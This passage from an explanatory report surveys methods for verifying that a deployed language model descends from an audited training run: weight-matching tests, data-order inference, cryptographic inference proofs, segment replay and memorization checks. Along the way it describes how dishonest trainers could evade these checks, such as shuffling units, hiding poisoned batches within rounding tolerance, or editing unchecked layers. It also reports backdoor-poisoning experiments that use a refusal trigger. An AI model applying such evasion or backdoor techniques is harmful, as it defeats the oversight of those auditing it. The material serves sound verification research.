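where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference between the number of unit i and that of its partner. If every unit has a partner with the same number, r is 1. With 4 units this happens by chance once in 24 times, and with 10 units once in 3,628,800. Real layers have thousands of units, and the test combines the evidence from all the layers.

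The result is a p-value, the probability that two models with independent random starts would line up at least this well. It isn't the probability that the two models are independent. Across many independent pairs, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a verifier who calls a pair related whenever p is below 0.001 will mislabel about one in a thousand independent pairs.

Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on 21 public models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs, and identified all 69 related pairs. They also measured how much the models' predictions for the next token differed, and this turned out to be a poor guide. Some of their results for Meta's Llama 2 7B show why:

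| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Really related? | Difference in predictions (log scale, lower is closer) | p-value from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original Llama 7B | No | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | −10.62 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Orca 2 7B | Yes | −10.34 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The two unrelated models make predictions closer to Llama 2's than its two descendants do. An agency that compared only predictions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about all four models.

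The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B. They detected a relation to Llama 2 even after heavy further training. Llemma, one of the related models, had been trained on 750 billion more tokens, over a third of the number Meta used to train Llama 2.

Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if they started from different random weights, even if they were trained on the same data or one learned by imitating the other's answers, a technique called distillation. A supplier that distilled a competitor's model and sold the result as its own work would therefore pass the test.

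Someone who knows about the test can also defeat the simple version by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, which takes almost no effort and doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test around a common kind of layer in which each unit computes two numbers and multiplies them. The test pairs up the units twice, once by each number, and checks whether the two pairings agree. An attacker who shuffles one set of numbers has to shuffle the other in the same way or the model stops working, so the pairings still agree.

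This version has no guaranteed error rate, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much like real p-values, and on every related pair they were practically zero. They remained practically zero when the team replaced a layer with a newly trained one twice as wide. The team also trained two models on the same data, with different random initializations and data orders, and compared them at four points with four tests. The lowest of the sixteen results was 0.027, which is unremarkable for that many results. A verifier who runs many comparisons has to expect a few low values and set the threshold accordingly.

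### Access to the answers only

If the contractor won't show its files, the agency can ask the deployed model and its own copy of W₁₀₀₀ the same questions and compare the answers. The answers will match word for word only if the agency reproduces the contractor's set-up, including the processors, the software versions and the number of requests the server handles together. All of these affect how the calculations are rounded, and choosing words at random adds further differences.

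*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that looks for traces of the recorded data order in the model's predictions and doesn't need identical answers. A model predicts text better just after training on it. This advantage fades as training goes on, but a small part of it lasts until the end.

In the one-weight model, each example has a lower loss when it comes last in training. If the model trains on a 4 and then a 0, its weight ends at 1, with a loss of 4.5 on the 4 and 0.5 on the 0. In the opposite order, the weight ends at 2, with a loss of 2 on each.

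For the real test, the verifier draws a random sample of documents from the training record and finds out how probable the deployed model considers each one. It then computes the rank correlation ρ between these probabilities and the documents' positions in training:

φ = ρ( log P(xᵢ), tᵢ )

P(xᵢ) is the probability of document i, and tᵢ is its position in the training order. If the trainer shuffled the data, a model from any other training run is unrelated to that order, whatever data it was trained on, so φ will be close to zero except by chance. A clearly positive φ means the deployed model descends from the recorded run.

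The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the sample has to be large. With 10,000 documents, a correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of about 0.16, which is too high to count as evidence. With a million documents, the same correlation gives about 10⁻²³. Much of the noise arises because some texts are easier to predict than others. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduced it by subtracting the log-probability that an unrelated model gives to each text, and then needed about a tenth as many queries.

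The tests covered 41 models, with 1 to 12 billion weights, that third parties had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models. For all but six, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸. Each test used 100,000 tokens of queries for a Pythia descendant and 5 million for an OLMo descendant. Three of the weakest results came from small Pythia descendants, and the fine-tuning that hid their origin had also made them much worse than their base model at predicting text.

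The test also exposed an error in a training record. Researchers often use the model pythia-2.8b-deduped to study how training works. According to its documentation, it was trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates, but its predictions follow the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Apparently somebody had mixed up the two versions, and comparing file hashes would never have revealed the mistake.

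Chat services often return words without their probabilities. Kuditipudi and colleagues simulated this case and still obtained low p-values when they estimated each probability from a single query. A chat page that adds its own instructions to every question could make the estimates worse.

The verifier also has to be sure that the training order is genuine. A dishonest supplier could take any model, sort documents by how well the model predicts them, and present the result as the training order. The correlation would then be perfect, but it would not be evidence of how the model was trained. The supplier must therefore have committed to the order before training, or derived it from the hashes of the data.

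Suppose the agency has only a collection of the model's answers and can't question the model itself. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two approaches to this harder problem. One looks for runs of eight tokens in the answers that also occur in the training data, and checks whether more of them come from late in training. It needs a very large amount of text. On a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens of output and 0.025 with 1.28 million. After another 43,000 steps of training, even 19.2 million tokens were not enough.

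The other approach needs much less text but requires some training. The verifier goes back to a late checkpoint, repeats the last part of the run several times with the data in new orders, and computes

z = (χ₀ − χ̄) / σ

where χ₀ is the log-probability of the text under the original model, χ̄ is the average under the repeats, and σ is their standard deviation. A high z means that the text fits the original order unusually well. With toy models of 3 million weights, repeating the last 2% of training was enough to get p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens of text.

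For a more realistic test, the team used existing checkpoints of OLMo 2, whose trainers had run the last 50 billion tokens in three different orders. With 640 tokens from the 7-billion-weight model, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave more than 0.06. Two repeats are too few for a steady estimate. The agency has the checkpoints, so it could run more repeats, but it would have to pay for each one. In the toy models, the method also stopped working after fine-tuning on about 1% as many documents as the original training used.

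### A proof for each answer

Statistical tests use many answers to identify a model, but they can't show that it wrote any particular one. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presented FlashProve, a prototype for showing that a model wrote a particular answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions that this would help when a routing service secretly substitutes another model to save money, or when an attacker tampers with the stream of words.

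The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights. After answering a question, it computes a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that the committed model produces that answer to that question. Anyone who has the commitment, the question and the answer can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the check fails if the answer came from a different model.

The team tested the system on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives these figures:

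| Quantity | Measured value |
|---|---|
| Size of the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Speed of making proofs on one H100 graphics processor | About 110 tokens per second |
| Preparation for each model | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Cost in graphics-processor time | About 72 times ordinary serving, 94 times at the heaviest load |

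A proof for 1,000 tokens therefore takes about nine seconds to make. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

If citizens send the agency 10,000 questions a day, and each request fills the 1,024 tokens, a contractor with a model like Maverick would need about 26 hours of H100 time a day to prove every answer, and each day's proofs would take up 188 gigabytes. The agency could reduce the computation and storage by waiting until the answers have gone out and then demanding proofs for a random 100 of them. If the contractor had used another model for 2% of the answers, the agency would have an 87% chance of picking at least one of those.

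The agency couldn't currently do this. Infobae reports that FlashProve handles only mixture-of-experts models, which activate part of the network for each token, and no more than 1,024 tokens at a time. Another limitation is that the proof applies to a version of the model that computes with whole numbers and chooses words by a fixed rule, while ordinary servers use floating-point numbers, which round differently, and often pick words at random.

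Because of this difference, a contractor could run exactly the right weights and still be unable to prove it. The developers scored 192 stored replies from ordinary inference, and none matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position, according to Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. FlashProve can also apply a looser rule that accepts some deviations, but then the proof no longer establishes how the text was generated.

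The agency also needs to check that the commitment comes from somebody it trusts, such as the supplier, because a contractor who provides both the commitment and the proof could commit to any model. A proof covers only the token positions the parties selected, so the agency needs to check those too. The main benchmark checked one generated token per request, although Ticong reports that checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference to the speed.

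The proof system may still contain mistakes. The team used a program called Lean to verify the protocol's security mathematically and wrote a slow proof checker with the same guarantee. The fast checker has no such guarantee, though it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. According to Help Net Security, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all describe the same system.

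Song (2026) claims to have removed the biggest obstacle in *FlashProve-Next*. His design would prove answers from ordinary floating-point servers, with random word choice, and would also cover hidden prompts. He reports no false alarms in 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations from five models. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, so writing the design into an agency contract would be premature.

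### Same weights, different instructions

xAI attributed Grok's statements about South Africa to an edit to its prompt. A check of the weights would not detect such an edit. In the explanation that VentureBeat quotes, xAI said the edit was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies. The quoted explanation does not mention any change to the weights.

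Outsiders had trouble determining the extent of the change's effects. Grok also questioned the death toll of the Holocaust around that time, and The Decoder noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible. With dated copies of the prompt from before and after 14 May, an auditor could have asked the model the same questions under both versions.

Besides publishing its prompts, xAI promised a team to watch for incidents around the clock, according to Engadget. Publication helps, but the published prompt may not be the one the server uses, just as a signed model directory on a disk may not be the one it uses. An auditor would need the server to log the complete input for each answer, and would need a way to check the log. Proofs like FlashProve's could eventually help, because they tie an answer to a particular input. If the contractor had added a hidden sentence, a proof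 for the citizen's question alone should fail.

Operators can also treat some questions differently. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes how Anthropic used a measure outside the model to make Claude Fable less helpful with questions about developing frontier language models, without telling users. The company changed this after public protest. Now, when a classifier (a program that sorts questions by topic) flags such a question, an older model answers it, and the user can see the switch.

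A dishonest contractor could use the same machinery to send every question that mentions a political party to a second model. An inspector who asked about parking permits would then find nothing wrong, even with a perfect test for descent. The agency's baseline should therefore include everything that can affect an answer:

- the standing instructions and the template that combines them with the question;
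- the documents that the system can look up;
- filters, classifiers and the rules for choosing between models;
- the settings for picking words, including any adjustment to their probabilities.

Most of these are small text files, and the agency could have the supplier or contractor hash and sign them along with the weights. The document collection will change more often, so it needs a new signature with each update.

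### Descent does not rule out tampering

Suppose the contractor trains W₁₀₀₀ further on 40,000 press releases from one party. The tests for descent would still identify the result as the agency's model. Cisco's score would probably be close to 1, the p-value from Zhu and colleagues would be practically zero, and the data-order test would most likely detect the supplier's original order in the model's predictions. All three methods detect a relation that survives fine-tuning. Their developers rightly consider this a strength, because people who steal a model usually alter it. But it also means that the agency would get the same result for a manipulated descendant as for an honest one.

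These tests can catch a contractor who has swapped in an unrelated model, or a supplier who falsely claimed to have trained its own. To rule out later changes to the weights, the agency needs an exact match with W₁₀₀₀, or a declared conversion that accounts for every difference. Either one shows only that the deployed model came from the one the supplier delivered, which the supplier may already have trained on party leaflets.

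## Replaying parts of the recorded training

A verifier can replay the recorded training to find out whether the supplier trained W₁₀₀₀ on leaflets it left out of the record. Repeating all 1,000 segments would take about as much computation as the original training, so a verifier with limited computing power replays a random sample.

### One segment, step by step

The supplier has to commit to the whole record before anyone draws the sample, and the randomness for the draw has to come from a source that neither side controls. *SciCheck* suggests the hash of the next block on a ledger, and the next day's public lottery numbers would probably work too.

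If the draw picks segment 300, which runs from W₂₉₉ to W₃₀₀, the verifier:

1. gets both checkpoints, the optimizer state, the batch order and the documents from the supplier, and checks them against the commitments;
2. loads W₂₉₉ and the optimizer state;
3. trains on the recorded batches in the recorded order, which produces a new set of weights, Ŵ₃₀₀;
4. computes the reproduction error;
5. rejects the segment if the error exceeds a tolerance fixed beforehand.

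The reproduction error is

e = ‖Ŵ₃₀₀ − W₃₀₀‖ / ‖Ŵ₃₀₀ − W₂₉₉‖

The numerator measures how far the replay ended from the recorded weights, and the denominator measures how far the replay moved the weights in total. The verifier needs the division to interpret the result, because a difference of 0.02 is trivial if the segment moved the weights by 100 but serious if it moved them by 0.05.

In the one-weight model, suppose the recorded segment starts with the weight at 1 and trains on the example 5. The replay moves the weight halfway to 5, so it ends at 3. If the recorded end is also 3, the error is 0. If the supplier secretly trained on a 9 as well, the recorded end is 6 and the error is 3/2 = 1.5. If the supplier skipped the segment and recorded the starting weight as the end, the error is 2/2 = 1.

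The supplier has to show the verifier only the documents in the drawn segments. Jia and colleagues point out that the supplier can keep the rest of its data private, as long as it published hashes of that data earlier.

The verifier still needs to check the hashes at the 999 joins between segments and the hash of the deployed file. If these checks pass, any change to the weights must have happened inside a segment, where a replay could detect it.

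The verifier also needs to check where the chain starts. If W₀ is supposed to be random, the verifier can regenerate it from the recorded seed. Jia and colleagues instead used a statistical test of whether the weights look randomly initialized. The test is quite sensitive to ordinary training. One image classifier failed it after seven steps on average, and a larger one failed after a single step. If the supplier started from somebody else's model, that model needs its own training record.

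### Why an honest replay rarely matches exactly

Computers store only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 first, and then 1, gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first should give −65,503, but the format can't represent that number, so the computer rounds it to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

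A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different processor types split it differently. Badash and colleagues ran the same small multiplication, whose correct answer is 0.002, on two NVIDIA processors. The A100 returned 0.0020 and the L40S returned 0.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) add in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that delays in fetching data from memory can change the order. They fixed the software version and the seed, and switched on the settings meant to make training repeatable. Runs on the same type of processor then gave identical results, but runs on three different types still produced different models.

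These differences start in the last digits and grow, because each training step begins from the slightly different weights produced by the previous one. Jia and colleagues measured this growth in an image classifier trained for 78,000 steps. They divided the gap between the original and the rerun by the distance between two models trained separately from different random starts. After a single step, the gap was 0.001 on this scale. When they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and the same batches, it was 0.955, so the rerun ended almost as far from the original as a separately trained model would.

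Settings for repeatable training reduced that gap to 0.569, but they slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and made no difference for a larger classifier. Verifiers therefore replay short segments, each starting from a recorded checkpoint, so that rounding differences have little time to grow.

### How much difference to tolerate

The verifier can find out what honest rounding looks like by training a model itself and then replaying parts of that training. *SciCheck* takes the largest error among these replays, e_max, and sets the tolerance δ at ten times that value, with a small minimum:

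δ = max(10 · e_max, 0.0001)

If the verifier's worst replay is off by 0.002, the tolerance is 0.02. This tolerance only works if the verifier's replays involve the same sources of error as the real check. A verifier who trains and replays on one kind of processor will underestimate the error to expect from an honest supplier who used another kind.

In *SciCheck*'s experiments, the tolerance for image classifiers ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, because these models use operations that aren't exactly repeatable on graphics processors. With a tolerance of 0.84, the check would still reject a segment that the trainer never ran, which has an error of 1, but it could miss a good deal of tampering.

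Even a tight tolerance can miss a small change to the training data. Suppose the one-weight model starts at 0 and trains on a batch of 100 examples, all of them 4 according to the record. The replay moves the weight to 2. In reality, the supplier replaced one of the 4s with a 0, so the average example was 3.96 and the recorded weight is 1.98. The error is 0.02/2 = 0.01, which passes at a tolerance of 0.02. A real segment has millions of weights and many batches, but a few altered documents may similarly shift the weights by less than the tolerance allowed for rounding.

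The choice of divisor matters too. Jia and colleagues divided the error by the distance between two separately trained models. If a segment moves the weights by only a fiftieth of that distance, a seemingly small error of 0.02 is as large as the segment's entire movement. Srivastava and colleagues say that errors from nondeterminism made possible the forged logs that defeated the original 2021 check.

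### Making replays exact

If honest replays matched the record bit for bit, the verifier could set the tolerance to zero. Replaying a segment would then reveal even a single undeclared leaflet, as long as it had changed the weights at all. Several groups have tried to make replays match exactly.

Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer and the verifier compute with extra digits and then round after each layer of the network. This removes nearly all the differences between their results, because the differences arise in the digits that rounding discards. Rounding fails when a value lies close to a rounding boundary. If the trainer gets 2.4999 and the verifier gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the verifier rounds the same way.

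If the verifier copied all of the trainer's rounding choices, it would make new mistakes. For example, if the trainer rounds 2.0001 down to 2 and the verifier has 1.9999, copying "down" would give 1 instead of 2. The trainer therefore marks values that are already close to a round number, and the verifier does not copy the rounding choice for those.

With this method, the team reproduced two training runs exactly on three types of NVIDIA processor. One run trained an image classifier from scratch, and the other fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The verifier needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so the trainer has to log millions of choices. For GPT-2, the compressed log took up about 20 megabytes per step.

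Each step used only 512 tokens of text, and the log grows in proportion to the text. A realistic pretraining batch of 4.7 million tokens would need about 180 gigabytes per step, even for this small model. The method doesn't yet cover training spread over many processors. A dishonest trainer could also pick whichever rounding choices led to the model it preferred. Srivastava and colleagues think there are too few borderline rounding choices to plant a chosen behaviour this way, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

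If replay reproduces checkpoints exactly, a verifier who can repeat the whole training can also locate a false segment easily. The verifier and the supplier each build a Merkle tree over their own checkpoints. If the roots differ, they compare hashes down the tree until they reach the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With the agency's 1,001 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A court or another expert then has to rerun only the segment leading to that checkpoint to see who is right.

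Badash and colleagues imitate the trainer's processor, which requires no change to the trainer's software. They fed carefully chosen numbers to three generations of NVIDIA chips to work out how each one orders and rounds its sums. Their program then reproduced 100,000 random matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor. The verifier needs to know only which chip the trainer used. Matrix multiplication is most of the computation in training, but they haven't yet built the program into a complete model, and other operations still need to be imitated in the same way.

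*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a full pretraining run that can be replayed exactly. The company Gensyn trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using software that performs every sum in a fixed order on any hardware and keeps the data in the same order for any number of processors. Gensyn published the dataset, a hash for each of the 80,957 steps and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can replay a step on a consumer graphics card or an Apple laptop and should get the same hash.

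The fixed order slows training. On the full cluster, ordinary software would have run about five times as fast, or nearly seven times as fast counting the time spent computing hashes. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained the model on a tenth as much text as the comparable OLMo 2 1B. The model scores 50.1 on a standard set of ten tests, against 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B.

A typical step took 48 processors 28 seconds, which is about 22 minutes of work for one such processor. The whole run would take one processor about three and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps. They write that the run results in a single hash that proves how the model was trained, but the hash is only a claim by the trainer until somebody replays the steps. The company's library for reproducible arithmetic is also proprietary, so a sceptical auditor would want an independent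 version.

Training that can be replayed exactly may become faster. *CertiSum* (2026) presents a method for training in a 4-bit number format that gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA processors, even when the trainer divides the work among them differently. It was often faster than ordinary 16-bit training, though some of that speed presumably comes from using 4-bit numbers. A supplier who already trains in this format would have little reason to refuse exact replay.

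Replaying reinforcement learning requires reproducing the exact text as well as the exact weights, since the model trains on answers it generated. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier can regenerate a model's outputs bit for bit on NVIDIA hardware if the operator records the type of processor, the exact weights, how the processors shared the work, the software versions, and the number of requests handled together at each step. The software must also avoid one class of operations whose order isn't fixed. The paper covers deployed models, but a supplier could log the same details for answers generated during training.

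### How many segments to replay

Let s be the share of segments that are false. A single random draw picks an honest segment with probability 1 − s. If the verifier makes k draws and every false segment fails its replay, the supplier escapes only if all k draws land on honest segments:

P(miss) = (1 − s)ᵏ

Suppose 20 of the agency's 1,000 segments are false, so s is 0.02. With 50 draws the chance of missing them all is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the agency catches the supplier about 64% of the time. To reach 95%, it needs

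k = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

or 149 draws, which means repeating about 15% of the training. The formula slightly overstates the number, because it allows the verifier to pick the same segment twice. Without repeats, 138 draws are enough.

Detection is much less likely if the supplier concentrated its leaflets in a few segments. With three false segments, replaying 50 segments at random catches the supplier about 14% of the time. With one false segment, the chance falls to 5%, and the agency would have to replay 950 segments to raise it to 95%. Random replay is therefore a good way to expose a supplier who skipped or falsified a large part of the training, but it is poor at finding a short intervention.

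Replaying more segments also raises the chance of wrongly accusing an honest supplier. If rounding pushes one honest segment in a thousand over the tolerance, a verifier who replays 149 segments has about a 14% chance of seeing at least one failure. The verifier should at least replay a failed segment a second time, preferably on the type of processor the supplier used.

The verifier can choose some segments deliberately instead of drawing them all at random. Jia and colleagues proposed replaying the segments that changed the weights most in each epoch, arguing that honest steps tend to be small and that a forger's errors are easier to see in large ones. But a supplier can compute the same ranking, and a handful of leaflets may not change the weights much. The agency can choose better because it knows what the complaint is about. If it can place the start of the tilt within a stretch of 20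 segments, it can replay all of them with 2% of the compute used for training, and sample the rest at random.

### A test on small networks

*SciCheck* tested random replay on three kinds of network with up to about 500,000 weights. One separated signal from background in physics data, one told cats from dogs, and one reconstructed handwritten digits. There were 2,700 training runs, some honest and some dishonest. In the dishonest runs, the trainer reversed the sign of some gradients, corrupted part of the training data, or stopped early and fabricated the rest of the record. For each run, the verifier replayed ten segments of 50 steps each and applied statistical checks to the gradients.

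The F1 score combines the share of dishonest runs that the verifier rejected with the share of its rejections that were correct. A perfect verifier scores 1, and one that rejected everything would have scored 0.40 here. *SciCheck* scored 0.966 on the physics data, 0.906 on the cats and dogs, and 0.976 on the digits. It rejected 4.4% of the honest runs on the cats and dogs, and none on the other two datasets. Most of this accuracy came from replay.

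The verifier rejected every run with reversed gradients or corrupted data, even when the trainer had corrupted only 10% of the examples. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the changes were spread over the whole run, so any segment would have revealed them. Fabricated runs were harder to catch, and the share that passed the replay was close to the formula's prediction:

| Share of the run fabricated | Predicted to pass ten draws | Passed in the experiments |
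|---|---|---|
| 10% | at most 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | at most 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | at most 0.1% | none |

The statistical checks hardly helped here. With them, between 31% and 47% of the runs with 10% fabrication still went undetected. According to the formula, 29 draws instead of 10 would have caught 95% of these runs.

The highest figure in the table comes from the cat and dog classifiers, where 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed. In 21 of them, none of the ten draws landed on a fabricated segment, mostly through bad luck. In the other run, the verifier drew a partly false segment, but the trainer had completed 35 of the segment's 50 steps before stopping, so the error was 0.58, within that verifier's tolerance of 0.65.

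Replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the complete verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model. This was mainly because the verifier first trained its own reference run, which the statistical checks require in full. A verifier who relies on replay alone could probably set the tolerance from a few segments, which would make the check much faster than retraining.

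It is unclear how much of this applies to the agency's model, which is about 14,000 times larger than the largest of these networks. The forgers in the experiments also did not try to fool the replay. They saved their last honest checkpoint repeatedly, which is about the easiest forgery to detect. No one tested the agency's main worry, a trainer who adds undeclared documents to otherwise honest batches. *SciCheck* expects replay to catch this, which seems right for large additions.

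### Replaying every step, but only the last layers

Sampling misses short interventions because it skips most of the training. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking every step but doing less computation on each one. Its method, Proof-of-Training-Steps, relies on the order in which a network computes its gradients. The calculation starts at the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into scores for the next token, and works back towards the first. A verifier who only wants to know how the last layer should change can stop the calculation almost immediately.

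For each step, the verifier loads the weights from just before it, freezes the early layers and trains the last one on the declared batch. The result should match the trainer's last layer except for rounding, because the gradient for that layer doesn't depend on the same step's updates to the other layers. If the two versions of the layer differ by more than they do in honest runs, the verifier rejects the step. At best, checking a step took a third as long as training it.

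The team fine-tuned four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights: Llama 3.2 1B, Falcon3 1B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. In each attack, the trainer declared a clean batch but had poisoned 10% to 75% of its examples to plant a backdoor. One kind of backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests that contained a trigger. It worked on 69% to 88% of these requests, depending on the model, when 25% of the batch was poisoned, and on 16% to 56% when 10% was poisoned.

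Checking only the last layer revealed the poisoning in three of the models when about 10% or more of the batch was poisoned. For Llama, it did so only when half the batch was poisoned, but including a few more layers made the check more sensitive. The team also had the trainer hide up to three poisoned steps between two checks, which made the cheating easier to detect because the hidden steps moved the weights further than the declared step alone would have.

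A tenth of a batch is a lot of poison in the agency's case. If its model had trained on batches of 1,024 sequences, like Pythia, that would be about 100 leaflets in a single step. A supplier with 300 leaflets could spread them over three segments of 143 steps each, an average of less than one per batch. The experiments didn't test amounts this small, and rounding differences might well hide them. Seddik and colleagues assume that both sides use identical hardware, and they haven't tested the method on pretraining, reinforcement learning or larger models. It doesn't suit LoRA either, because LoRA leaves the last layer unchanged.

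The verifier also never checks the early layers, and each new check accepts the trainer's latest weights as its starting point. A trainer could therefore edit an early layer, apply correct updates to the last layers, and pass every check. The experiments don't include this attack. Occasionally replaying a randomly chosen step in full would help, but it would catch the edit only if the trainer made it during that step.

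The agency couldn't use the method on its existing record, because the method requires the weights from before every step and the supplier kept them only once per segment. Covering several steps at a time doesn't solve this, because detection got worse when the team let up to four steps pass between checks. The frozen early layers no longer matched the ones the trainer had kept updating. The verifier would have had to work alongside the supplier during training and receive each new set of weights as it was produced.

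## Testing the record without replaying it

If the agency can replay only 50 of its 1,000 segments, it can first test all of them with methods that need less compute, then use the results to choose the 50.

### How far the weights moved

The simplest test measures the distance between consecutive checkpoints:

mᵢ = ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖

The verifier plots these distances in order and looks for segments that stand out. The agency has to read about 28 terabytes of weights to do this, but it doesn't have to train or run the model.

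The distances vary in honest training too. In the main experiment by Choi and colleagues, the learning rate rose for the first 2,000 steps and then fell to a tenth of its peak, and the updates shrank with it. A verifier should therefore compare each segment with its neighbours instead of setting one limit for the whole run.

Suppose the supplier trained one model on the declared data and another on data that included party leaflets. It could present the first half of one run and the second half of the other as a single run. Both halves would be genuine, but the two checkpoints at the join would come from unrelated models and be far apart. Choi and colleagues simulated this by switching between two GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint, and the distance between consecutive checkpoints jumped at the switch.

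Large additions of data are also visible in the plot. The GPT-2 model had 124 million weights and a record of 18 segments, each 1,000 steps long. The team secretly added data to one segment, either 50% more web text of the usual kind or 5% more text from GitHub, a site for program code. Both additions produced a spike. For a Pythia model with 70 million weights, about 3% more text of the usual kind was enough to produce a spike in the middle of training.

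A spike may have an innocent cause, since training can become unstable without interference. A smooth plot doesn't rule out manipulation, because if the supplier added leaflets to every segment, the whole curve would rise and no segment would stand out. Choi and colleagues note that a trainer could also hide a large change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reports, though they don't know whether this is possible without making the model worse.

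### Traces of recent documents

A more informative test uses the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. For a document d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorization as

M(d, W) = L_held-out(W) − L(d, W)

where L(d, W) is the model's loss on the document and L_held-out(W) is its average loss on documents that the trainer kept out of training. The change in memorization over segment i is

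ΔM(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the weight in the one-weight model starts at 1 and moves to 3 after training on the example 5. The loss on the 5 falls from 8 to 2. If the held-out example is a 2, its loss is 0.5 both before and after. Memorization of the 5 therefore rises from −7.5 to −1.5, a change of 6. It is still negative because the 5 remains harder to predict than the held-out 2. Some real documents are much harder to predict than others, so the change in memorization is more useful to the verifier than its level.

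In GPT-2, the average memorization of a segment's documents was highest at the checkpoint saved right after that segment, then gradually faded. The same pattern appeared when the model went through the data a second time, but disappeared when the team assigned documents to segments in a random order instead of the true one. Most individual documents showed the effect, so a verifier can test only a small random sample from each segment.

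The sample can also test whether the declared order is right. The verifier takes the median ΔM of documents from the whole training set and counts how many of the segment's documents lie above it. If the segment's documents were no different from the rest, each would have a 50% chance of lying above the median, and 65 or more out of 100 would do so only about once in 570 tries. Combined with a seed derived from the data, this test can expose a supplier who substitutes another dataset.

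Choi and colleagues estimate that these tests take 1.3% as much computation as the original training when the verifier samples 1% of the documents. For each segment, the verifier measures the loss four times on samples of that size: on the segment's documents at both checkpoints, on documents from the whole training set, and on held-out documents. Measuring a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same document, which gives 4 × 1% / 3 ≈ 1.3%. The agency could replay about 13 segments with the same computation. The estimate doesn't include hashing the data or replaying the segments that look suspicious.

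### Skipped documents

A supplier may claim to have trained on more data than it did. For instance, it could declare a balanced collection of political texts but skip half of it. The verifier can estimate the largest share the supplier could have skipped.

To do this, the verifier finds the value of ΔM below which the lowest 10% of held-out documents fall, and counts how many of the segment's documents fall below it too. If the model trained on all of them, few should. In general, let p be the chosen share of held-out documents, F the share of the segment's documents below the same value, and κ the share that the trainer skipped. The skipped documents behave like held-out ones, so about κ·p of the segment's documents are skipped ones with low values. Any others with low values can only raise F, so

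F ≥ κ·p, and therefore κ ≤ F/p

Suppose 1% of the documents in an honest segment fall below the line. The bound is then 1%/10% = 10%, so the verifier can say that the supplier skipped at most about a tenth of the segment. If the supplier skipped half the segment, 5.5% of the documents fall below the line (0.5 × 10% = 5% from the skipped half and 0.5 × 1% = 0.5% from the rest), and the bound rises to 55%.

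The verifier would have to replay the segment to confirm that documents were skipped, because a bound of 55% doesn't prove it. Skipping 5% of the documents would raise the bound only from 10% to 14.5%. If the agency's segments held 143 batches of 1,024 documents each, a 1% sample would be about 1,460 documents, and chance alone would typically shift the bound by about 3 percentage points. The agency would need a larger sample to detect a 5% omission reliably.

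Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 with 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data missing and repeated the test with 20 random seeds. The bound on missing data consistently separated honest segments from those with data missing, even when only 5% was missing. On honest Pythia segments, the bound was useful for the models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, but too loose for the one with 70 million. For the 1-billion-weight model, it was about 5% even with checkpoints 5,000 steps apart.

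In the published version of the paper, Choi and colleagues show that the bound can fail by coming out below the true share if fewer of the skipped documents than expected have low values. This happened in some of their own tests. The derivation also assumes that the trainer skipped documents at random. A supplier that skipped only near-copies of documents it kept might get a misleadingly low bound, because the model would learn much of the missing text anyway.

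### Joined and invented checkpoints

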